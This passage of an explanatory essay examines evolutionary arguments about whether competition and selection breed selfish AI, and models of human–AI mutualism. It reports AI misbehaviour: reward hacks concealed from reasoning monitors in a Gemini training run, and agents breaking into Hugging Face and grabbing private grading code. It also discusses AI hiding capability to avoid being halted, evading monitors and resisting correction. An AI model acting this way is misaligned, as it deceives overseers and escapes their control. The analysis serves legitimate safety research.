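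Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete groups whose members don't, but humans would benefit only if groups of humans and AI did better than groups made up entirely of AI. Finally, AI might become more moral as it becomes more intelligent. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reasoning can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI acts on them.

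Today's chatbots are helpful because developers trained them to be. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that developers mostly choose what keeps them competitive, so their deliberate choices are natural selection in another form.

### Two lineages with slightly different growth rates

Suppose a careful lineage of AI adds 10% more copies each month, while a careless one adds 11% because its developer skips some checks. The careless lineage starts with 1% of all copies. The ratio of careless to careful copies grows by a factor of 1.11/1.10 each month, an increase of about 0.9%. At that rate, the careless lineage needs about 508 months, or 42 years, to reach half of all copies, and another 42 years to reach 99%.

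Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. If the two lineages grew by those percentages every day, the careless one would reach half of all copies in about 17 months.

As with Hardin's two savings accounts, the result depends on nothing else changing. Hendrycks cites the Price equation as a general description of how traits evolve, and it shows what else could change:

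Δz = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Δz is the change in the average value of a trait z, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, W is the average of w, and d is the difference between a copy's trait and the original's. Cov stands for covariance and E for the average. The covariance term is the effect of selection. The average term is the effect of changes made during copying, such as when a developer alters a model before releasing the next version.

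Let z be 1 for careless copies and 0 for careful ones, and suppose half of all copies are careless. The first term is then 0.0023, so selection raises the careless share from 50% to 50.23% in a month. If developers also find and retrain 1% of the new careless copies each month, the second term is −0.0050 and the careless share falls. In this example, retraining more than about 0.9% a month reduces the careless share whatever its size.

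Developers can therefore easily cancel a small competitive advantage if they can recognise AI that disregards humans and are willing to change it. Hendrycks's critics think developers can do this, at least for now.

### Boudry and Friederich's reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Blind natural selection often produces selfish animals, whereas breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

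They describe the difference using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. A population can be more or less Darwinian, depending on where it falls on several scales, such as how accurately it copies traits and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case, because they copy themselves but have no source of variation.

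AI evolves in a less Darwinian way than most animals, partly because traits pass between lineages. A developer can borrow an idea from a competitor, especially one that publishes its work, whereas a finch inherits only from its parents. Bacteria also exchange genes across lineages. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix.

Transfer can also separate a useful trait from a harmful one. Suppose the careless lineage grows at 11% because its better memory adds two percentage points, while its carelessness drives away customers and subtracts one. If the careful developer copies the memory, its lineage will grow at 12% and pull ahead. But transfer protects people only if care also helps a lineage grow, because if carelessness is itself the advantage, competitors can copy that too, and it will spread faster than it could by inheritance alone.

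Designers can also make large, planned changes, whereas animals mostly evolve through small modifications. Engineers can replace a whole design because they have some idea of what the new one will do. OpenAI, for example, developed GPT-5 itself rather than letting varied copies of GPT-4 compete in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich think that who does the selecting matters most. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, and Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out AI that shows signs of deceit or power-seeking. But domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Some breeders have wanted fierce dogs, and an army might want lethal AI.

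This reply shows that Lewontin's conditions alone don't make selfish AI likely. It is weaker against Hendrycks's point about competition, because a developer that would prefer docile AI may have to build a less docile kind to stay in business. Boudry and Friederich add that even AI in charge of its own design would probably plan its evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That might prevent natural selection, but AI that plans its successors could still disregard people.

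### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI in the journal PNAS. Evolvable AI is AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The paper's abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment.

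Tierra, an early artificial-life simulation, is an example of an ecosystem. Its programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and some have evolved into parasites and even parasites of parasites. Müller and his co-authors see a newer system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as moving toward such an ecosystem. It picks a program from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. The new versions can become better at writing programs.

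Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a case of selective breeding, because people chose the tests of programming skill that determine which versions reproduce. It still meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution, but nothing in it reproduces outside human control.

Müller and his co-authors doubt that the comparison with domestication is reassuring. They argue that people have bred animals and crops for traits that don't affect human control, such as fur colour or the size of corn stalks, but will breed AI for intelligence, which does. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the team work, similarly warns that selecting AI for higher benchmark scores may erode control. The contrast is too sharp, since people have also bred dogs for obedience, which affects control, although they haven't bred dogs to be more intelligent than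 their owners.

Boudry points to chess programs, which became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example is a limited test, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An AI agent that can run commands on a company's computers has many more ways to cause trouble as it improves.

Another objection is that AI has no single breeder, because once a developer publishes a model, thousands of people can modify and copy it. Even if the developer selected for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for skill at evading filters. Boudry answers that medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, and that the varied preferences of AI's breeders make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. He compares AI bred for engagement with cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, because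 in both cases the harm is real but comes from human intentions.

Whether blind selection or a greedy company is responsible for a harm matters for preventing it, though it makes little difference to the person harmed. A government can fine a company for breeding manipulative AI, but feral AI has no breeder to fine.

Both sides agree that feral AI would be hard to eliminate. Müller and his co-authors liken containment measures to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million self-copying programs, 100 of which can evade a security measure that destroys 99% of the rest. After one use, about 1% of the survivors can evade it. If the programs multiply back to their former number each time, that share rises to 50% after the second use and 99% after the third. Boudry expects defenders to keep adapting too, as they have for decades against computer viruses, without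 a truly catastrophic outcome.

### The reply to Boudry and his answer

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary that PNAS published in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even if people keep control of it, because breeders will have to judge complex AI by its visible behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

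Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

Müller and colleagues add that AI could use deception to gain leverage over people, and use that leverage to gain new capabilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without instruction or permission. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they call for regulation before scientists are certain of the danger.

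Boudry agrees that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents, but he distrusts precaution as a general principle because delay can also kill people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. On testing, he replies that breeders domesticated dogs over thousands of years by judging their visible traits, without knowing anything about genes.

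He also thinks that current AI only appears to deceive. The genes for a moth's deceptive markings spread if the markings fool predators, but he argues that a language model's future does not depend on whether it fools its user.

That may be true of a single conversation, but developers also choose between versions of a model. A version that hides its faults may pass tests that a more candid version fails, and the developer may then build the next model from it. Boudry accepts that deception could evolve if it outcompeted honesty over many generations. He doubts that this is happening, since developers retrain models when they notice deception, but this argument depends on how much deception they notice.

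### Whether breeders can select for concealment

Unlike a dog, an advanced AI system might understand what it is being selected for. Boudry and Friederich concede that a selfish AI with this understanding would try to hide its selfishness. But they object that this argument is nearly circular, because it assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They also say that for deception to evolve in a truly Darwinian way, AI would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without its designers responding effectively.

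Selection can favour concealment without any motive to conceal. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a program, and 100 of them take a forbidden shortcut. Of these, 90 mention the shortcut in their reports and 10 don't. The developer discards the 90 that mention it, leaving 910 versions. The share that takes the shortcut falls from 10% to 1.1%, but none of the remaining versions that take it report it.

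The developer has made shortcuts much rarer, so judging by visible behaviour has worked fairly well so far. But if the shortcut improves test scores, the developer may copy the silent versions more often than the honest ones. If it copies them 1.5 times as often in each round, the silent versions will make up 39% of all versions after ten more rounds.

Google has reported a similar shift in a real model. Many models write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and developers read it to see how they reached it. During training, a model can learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning in one training run.

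According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The penalty would have made the model's reasoning look better, because fewer hacks were mentioned in it, while making the model hack more often.

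In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. However, Google describes a single small run that did not contribute to any model it released, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

The result is a partial answer to Boudry and Friederich's objection. The model did not need a selfish goal or a wish to deceive to become less open about its shortcuts, because training made higher-scoring responses more likely. This selection was among one model's responses, not among models that reproduce. The result doesn't show that the model wanted to preserve itself or that later models would inherit the habit.

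Google could still count the silent hacks, because they left traces in the solutions. Developers can therefore find concealment by examining evidence that training did not penalise, but if they then penalise that evidence too, they may lose it in the same way. Dragan and Popa present the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this, though it occasionally tried to manipulate its grading during training.

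Hendrycks suggests examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but doubts this would be enough. People who believe their own excuses are more convincing than people who know they are lying. Selection could likewise favour AI that internally misrepresents a harmful plan as safe, and its honest reports would still mislead people.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the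 test was scored.

METR's finding suggests that the agents were trying to score well. Knowing how the scoring works can help an agent do that, whether or not it helps the agent survive. This explanation is simpler than that of a reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, who calls the agents' behaviour a form of self-preservation and replication. The agents seriously disregarded the rules and other people's property in pursuit of a goal, but they could have done so without any history of natural selection.

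Selection during the attack would mean that agents that took part left more copies or successors than agents that didn't, and the reported findings don't establish this. Earlier training may well have rewarded similar behaviour, as it did in Google's run, but confirming that would require evidence about the training.

One part of evolution, the passing on of traits, does seem to have been present. On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). If agents can read about each other's methods and reuse the ones that work, methods can spread and improve without any agent reproducing. If a developer deleted the agents but left the message board in place, later agents could pick up the same methods.

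Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to judge such cases. They would check whether a system can:

- start new copies of itself
- pass on lasting features such as memories, tools or code
- change those features
- face selection pressure, for example from test scores, sales or attempts to shut it down
- act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or similar means.

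The agents in the Hugging Face attack had outside access and could pass on methods through their message board, but the findings described here don't show that they reproduced on their own. Rana and Singh would also require developers to record where each version of an agent's instructions, memories and tools came from. These records would help investigators tell inherited behaviour from behaviour that an agent worked out for itself.

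### Selection among models, firms and institutions

Competition can favour one trait among models and another among the firms that make them. What counts as success also differs.

| What competes | What differs | How traits carry over | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Abilities and behaviour | Developers reuse code, data and designs | More copies or successors |
| Firms | Products and spending on safety | Staff keep up routines, and rivals imitate them | More revenue and investment |
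| Institutions | Rules and reliance on AI | New members learn the rules, and other institutions copy them | Survival, funding and influence |

Customers and developers often favour obedient models. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, and that newer models do better on alignment tests. This is evidence against the view that competition simply favours selfish AI. But the tests measure only what developers can observe, so higher scores could reflect better behaviour, better concealment or both.

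Whether competition among firms favours safety depends on who bears the losses from accidents. Boudry and Friederich note that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers value safety and regulators demand it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to predictions that competition would lower its standards.

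Suppose an AI firm can save £10 million a year by skipping safety work, but this creates a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs £2 billion. The expected cost is £20 million a year, so a firm that had to pay for all the damage would do better to be careful. But a firm worth £400 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is £4 million a year and it profits by skipping the work. Such a firm also has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and in that time it may outgrow its careful competitors.

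Legislators could change this result by requiring firms to carry insurance for the full damage. Lawsuits can also make carelessness more expensive. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulating AI may be harder than regulating aircraft or reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed. Boudry and Friederich still think that such a system will be tested in many ways because it has many uses, so no single pressure would favour selfishness. That seems right for faults that users notice, but varied use offers less protection against faults that appear only in rare circumstances.

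Selection among institutions is the least Darwinian of the three. Boudry and Friederich classify empires and human societies as marginal cases because they can grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. There are also few of them, and most last a long time, so blind selection has little to act on. Imitation can spread practices much faster. If one court hands its routine judgments to AI and clears its backlog, other courts may copy it within a few years, before anyone has checked whether the judgments are fair.

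## Whether dependence on humans keeps AI beneficial

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them. Many species need each other, and some of these mutualisms are extremely old. But each partner does best if it gives less and still receives as much, so selection pushes both to contribute as little as possible. This is why *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* treats breakdown as a constant possibility, even in long-established partnerships.

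### How mutualisms break down

Peas, clover and other legumes feed bacteria called rhizobia, which live in their roots and supply them with nitrogen. A partner in such a mutualism may evolve into a parasite, switch to another host or start living on its own, according to *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*.

Legumes pick up their symbiotic bacteria, rhizobia, from the soil rather than inheriting them. Selection in the soil favours bacteria that survive well on their own, even if this makes them worse partners. *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum* notes that bacteria acquired from the environment often lose the ability to live with a host at all.

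Stress can also end a partnership. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids until the exchange broke down under stress that threatened both. If each partner's needs stop the other from adapting, living alone may be the best way to survive.

A mutualism can turn into parasitism without either species evolving if their population sizes change. *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism* (Mian, Billiard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of plants that feed ants in return for protection. A few ants protect the plant poorly, while a very large number can eat more than their protection is worth.

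Partners can defend themselves by choosing whom to deal with or by punishing those who give too little. A legume, for example, can send fewer supplies to roots whose bacteria provide little nitrogen. As Mohseni points out, this works only if the bacteria need what the legume withholds.

### Mitochondria and domesticated species

Some very unequal partnerships last. Mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, and the cell now makes more than 95% of their proteins outside them, according to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*. A mitochondrion can't live outside the cell, and the cell largely controls what it does.

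*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in chinchillas' guts, where there is little oxygen, has lost its mitochondria completely. Other cells in such places no longer use mitochondria to get energy from oxygen, but they keep shrunken versions for other essential jobs, such as assembling the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins contain. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, explain that *Monocercomonoides* assembles these clusters with a set of bacterial proteins instead.

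Its closest relative has both the bacterial system and a shrunken mitochondrion. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers that the bacterial system probably replaced the mitochondrial one before the mitochondrion was lost. Between the two events, the partnership would have looked intact even though the cell no longer needed the mitochondrion for this job.

Such losses seem to be rare. *Monocercomonoides* is the only organism that biologists have conclusively shown to have no mitochondria, though the roughly 140 known species of its group may all lack them, according to *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*. Dependence can therefore last a very long time if even one essential job has no substitute. Judging how long AI will depend on people would require knowing whether people still do any such job, as well as how much of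 the total work they do.

In domestication, one species gains much control over another's reproduction and care. Wheat and dogs have multiplied under human control, but working horses became scarce once tractors replaced them. Mohseni concludes that unequal partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. If AI became far stronger than humans, people would be the domesticated species instead of the ones breeding docile AI.

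### Helping humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao examine whether selection could favour AI that helps people even though helping slows its growth. They find that benefits to humanity in general are not enough. If one lineage keeps people healthy and they then build more data centres, rival lineages can use the data centres too, so the helpful lineage has slowed its own growth without gaining an advantage over them.

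An AI that helps people can gain an advantage if a failure hits all its instances at once and people restore helpful AIs first. Helping then puts it at a small disadvantage in every normal period but gives it a large benefit after a disaster.

In a hypothetical example, helping reduces an instance's growth by 5% in each cycle of training and deployment. In one cycle out of 50, a failure destroys every instance, and people restore all the helpful ones and no others. The table compares lineages after 49 normal cycles and one failure. A value of 1 is the size a lineage with no helpful instances would have reached without the failure.

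| Share of instances that help | Size after 49 normal cycles | Share restored | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 10% | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 40% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.08 |

The lineage in which 40% of instances help ends up almost twice as large as the one in which every instance helps. The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure destroys it.

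Lo and Zhao derive a general formula for the share of helpful instances that selection favours when people restore systems after failures but give no rewards at other times:

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/r − (1 − p) × (hA/hH)/r

If the result is below 0, f is 0, and if it is above 1, f is 1. The symbols are:

- f is the share of a lineage's instances that help people. This is what alignment means in the model.
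- p is the chance that a cycle brings a failure affecting the whole lineage.
- c is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping.
- s is the chance that people restore a helpful instance. They restore an unhelpful one with a chance of 1 − s.
- r is 2s − 1, the difference between those two chances.
- hA is the number of instances that each instance leaves after a failure through the lineage's own efforts.
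- hH is the number it leaves in addition if people restore it.

The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with the resources that helping requires. The second subtracts the protection people mistakenly give to unhelpful instances, and the third subtracts the protection the lineage provides for itself.

The first term comes from maximising long-run growth. If people make no mistakes and the lineage can't restore itself, growth per cycle depends on f through p × log(f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − c × f). This peaks where p/f = (1 − p) × c/(1 − c × f), which simplifies to f = p/c.

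With p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, as in the example above, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of restoring a helpful instance (s) | Self-restoration relative to human help (hA/hH) | Calculation | Helpful share (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 − 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.12 − 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.40 − 0.12 − 0.31 | 0 |

Helpfulness disappears when the AI lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 23% of what people provide, so AI can still depend heavily on people after it has lost any reason to help them. Even if the lineage can't restore itself at all, helpfulness disappears once s falls below about 0.78.

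The formula assumes that instances choose independently, so a lineage can hedge by having some instances help and others not. Lo and Zhao also work out the case where all instances of a lineage act alike, as copies of one model might. Selection then favours either helping every time or never helping. With s = 0.9 and no self-restoration, a lineage that never helps wins, whereas independent instances would help 28% of the time.

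Rewards in normal times can make a much larger difference. Let B be the reward, as a fraction of what an instance normally produces. If r × B is at least c, selection favours helping every time. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.05, a reward of 6.25% is enough, however well the AI can restore itself. Customers' payments could be such a reward if customers can tell which systems help and if the systems they pay for also benefit everyone else.

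### Why some helpfulness may be too little

Selection may favour some helpfulness but not enough for humans to survive. In the model, helpful instances raise human population growth, unhelpful ones lower it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If the effects can grow without limit, the share that humans need is:

required share = harm / (benefit + harm)

Here harm is the effect of one unhelpful instance, and benefit is the effect of one helpful instance. If a helpful instance does twice as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, the required share is one third. In the example, perfect targeting gives a share of 0.40, which is enough, but 90% accuracy gives 0.28, which is too low.

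After a shortfall, the outcome depends on whether AI can recover without people. If it can't, a declining human population restores fewer AI systems, later failures reduce the number of AI systems, and people can recover. If AI can grow without human help, and faster than humans do, the human population declines towards zero. Improving AI's ability to restore itself therefore harms people both by weakening its reason to help them and by allowing it to outlast them.

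The outcome can also depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different sequences of failures. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations. Early failures can favour humans because they slow AI's expansion while people build their capacity to restore it.

Lo and Zhao tested how demanding the requirement is by drawing 400,000 random combinations of values, all with AI that couldn't restore itself. Only 2.4% gave enough helpfulness. With a reward of 20% in normal times, 36.4% did. These percentages aren't probabilities, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges of values for illustration and had no record of comparable failures from which to estimate p.

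### How AI's reason to help could weaken

AI can come to need people less as it develops. In the example with 90% accuracy, helping people uses 5% of an instance's resources and gains it 0.8 of the benefit of being restored by humans. If a lineage can get the same protection by spending 4% of its resources on its own backups, selection favours lineages that make backups and don't help people.

Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances after a failure, each doubling of the population halves the help available per instance. If hA/hH starts at 0.06, the favoured share of helpful instances falls from 0.20 to zero after two doublings.

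People may also stop rewarding helpful systems. Checking what each system does takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people may leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people with different inherited habits, which would take generations. Companies and governments could face the same problem within a few years, but they can agree to share the work.

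Another option is to restrict systems that don't help. In one of their examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, merely appearing helpful by 15% and escaping control by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. If the penalty is weaker, selfish systems grow faster. If it is stronger, systems that merely appear helpful do better, because genuinely helpful ones are sometimes penalised by mistake.

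If controls end and people no longer favour helpful systems, those systems can quickly decline relative to selfish ones. If helping shrinks a lineage by 5% per cycle relative to a selfish one, an always-helpful lineage falls to about 8% of its former relative size after 50 cycles without failures. Lo and Zhao put a human generation at 25 to 120 cycles, so this could happen within one generation.

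### When exchange can benefit both sides

In his study of bargaining, Mohseni distinguishes between how well off each side would be if they had never met and how well off it would be if they failed to agree. A shopkeeper who pays a protection racket prefers paying to having his windows smashed, but he was better off before the racketeers arrived. An agreement can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to both sides without being a mutualism.

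In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to keep up their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of what it could, where θ is its independence from humans. θ ranges from 0, where the AI produces nothing without humans, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

An AI that doesn't care about humans compares two options. With human cooperation it produces an amount proportional to 1 − x. With all the resources but no cooperation, it produces an amount proportional to θ. It gains from cooperation only if x is less than 1 − θ. An agreement that leaves both sides better off is therefore possible only if:

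θ < 1 − max(xh, xm)

Here xh is the share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI, and xm is the share that sustains their contribution. The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition, because it multiplies the AI's output equally under both options. But Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will also be more independent.

In his numerical example, human well-being is 1 − e^(−g × x), where x is the human share of resources and g is how productive resources are when humans hold them. Before AI, humans hold all resources and g is 1, so their well-being is 0.63. AI raises g to 3, so a third of the resources now gives them the same well-being. If 5% of resources is enough to sustain their contribution, the larger of the two shares is one third, so the limit on θ is two thirds.

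| AI's independence (θ) | Upper limit on the human share | Human well-being at that limit | Before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.63 |

At θ = 0.5, a human share of 40% would make both sides better off. At θ = 0.8, human work still adds a fifth to the AI's potential output, but the AI would reject any agreement that restored humans to their old position. Comparative advantage doesn't solve this, since it implies only that human work adds something.

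### Who gains from the bargain

Even when a good agreement is possible, the two sides may reach a bad one. If θ is again 0.5 and humans would lose half their former well-being if talks failed, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them about 13% of the resources. They would accept, because refusing would be no better, and would end up half as well off as before AI.

Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values. In 62.3% of them, some agreement could have benefited both sides even if the AI had no concern for humans, but the bargain did so in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges chosen, as do those from the random draws in the insurance model.

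Human groups may also undercut each other. If the AI can buy the same work or materials from several groups, the groups compete until each gets no more than it would have had without an agreement. In another example, the 5% of people who control what the AI depends on, such as computer chips, stay better off until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI has no goodwill toward them. Everyone else needs a good deal of goodwill at much lower values of θ, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose. Controls on chips could therefore give a few people leverage without protecting the rest.

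Humans might also threaten the AI with losses. If the AI didn't need them at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output to keep their old position in the example. That threat might prevent conflict, but the AI would be better off without humans, so the relationship would no longer be a mutualism.

An AI that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people may halt its development even when continuing could benefit both sides. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its ability, whether or not it cares about them. Mohseni therefore recommends securing binding commitments while people can still stop the transition, and not basing the decision to stop on capability alone.

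### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, only an AI that values human well-being will give people anything without a threat. Mohseni measures alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on human well-being instead of its own goal. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the weight has to exceed:

κ / (κ + u′)

κ is what the AI produces towards its goal from one unit of resources, and u′ is what humans gain from a little more at the share that restores their old position. In the example, u′ is about 1.1. The required weight is 0.90 when κ is 10 and 0.999 when κ is 1,000. The exact values depend on the units of measurement, but the required weight rises towards 1 as κ grows.

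This assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable, so extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans. Among the tested cases with high independence, high bargaining power and high human losses from disagreement, the median required weight was 0.984 under this assumption and 0.511 when the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with its capability. The claim that AI needs nearly perfect alignment therefore depends on how its goals are built, which the model doesn't predict.

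### Sanctions on misaligned variants

Alignment also has to survive competition among AI systems. An aligned variant leaves a share xa of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one keeps everything. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, misaligned ones spread when:

σ × q < xa

Suppose aligned variants leave 35% of their resources to humans, and misaligned variants lose half of theirs when caught. If monitors catch 60% of misaligned variants, the expected penalty is 30%, which is less than aligned variants give up, so misalignment spreads. If monitors catch 80%, the expected penalty is 40% and misaligned variants die out.

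The result can change if AI systems do the monitoring. As misaligned variants become more common, fewer monitors report them. If the detection rate is 80% when nearly all monitors are aligned, misaligned variants that start below 12.5% of the population die out, while those that start above it take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

Sanctions here include a developer withdrawing an AI system or customers leaving it, so the breeders who would keep AI domesticated also apply sanctions. Under the model's assumptions, a variant that keeps more resources spreads faster. But where customers pay extra for systems that treat people well, an aligned variant may need much less protection.

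### Where the two models differ

Lo and Zhao's insurance model and Mohseni's bargaining model measure dependence and alignment differently, so a value of 0.4 in one doesn't correspond to 0.4 in the other.

| | Insurance model | Bargaining model |
|---|---|---|
| What AI needs from people | Restoration after failures, and possibly rewards | Labour, institutions and infrastructure |
| Meaning of alignment | Share of instances that help people | Weight on human well-being |
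| Why indifferent AI would benefit people | Helpful lineages grow faster | People would otherwise stop contributing |
| What people have to do | Tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones | Withhold something that AI can't get elsewhere |
| Standard for humans | Their population doesn't die out | They are better off than before AI |

Survival is a much lower standard than being better off, because a large human population could survive and still be miserable.

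The models seem to disagree about AI that can manage without people. In the insurance model, rewards can keep it fully helpful, but in the bargaining model it gives indifferent humans' shares away only under threat or out of concern for them. They differ because a reward works only if people can offer something that increases the AI's growth, and at θ = 1 they have nothing that does.

In both models, AI is also a party with its own interests. If AI remains a tool, the other party is its owners, and Mohseni notes that the weight on human well-being then measures how much they care about everyone else. His argument would still apply to people whose work the owners no longer need.

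Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reaches a more hopeful result. In his simulations, humans and AI settle into a stable mutualism under suitable governance. Too little governance can lead to domination, and too much can suppress AI's development. However, his equations assume that governance is stabilising. The simulations therefore show what governance could achieve if it lasted, while Lo and Zhao ask whether people would keep putting resources into it.

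### Whether an independent AI would leave humans alone

An AI that no longer needs people may also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni attributes this objection to Matthew Barnett, who adds that satisfying people who care only about consumption would take few resources. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less incentive to deceive people.

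Mohseni accepts part of the objection. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, the end of the mutualism leaves them no worse off than before AI. This fails if the AI wants the same land, energy or materials, since it can outbid people for them without any hostility. Humans have similarly cleared forests for land while needing nothing from most of the species that lived there.

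The disagreement therefore depends on how much the AI wants. An AI with a modest goal might have no use for farmland, while one with an unlimited goal could use any land it got. Economic growth would make people cheaper to support, but it wouldn't give an indifferent AI a reason to support them.

People may also want to be able to correct the AI, which would interfere with even a modest goal. Mohseni calculates how much the AI would have to care about people to accept this. Suppose control counts for 20% of people's well-being, and full control gives them a 50% chance of correcting an AI that would otherwise achieve its goal completely. The AI then has to give human well-being a weight of at least 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71, to accept full control. At a 25% chance, the minimum falls to 0.56, so the AI has to care more about people to accept more effective oversight.

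Legal rights could support trade between people and AI as long as each side gains more from trading than from breaking the rules. Once the AI needs nothing from people, the law has to rely on enforcement. If another AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

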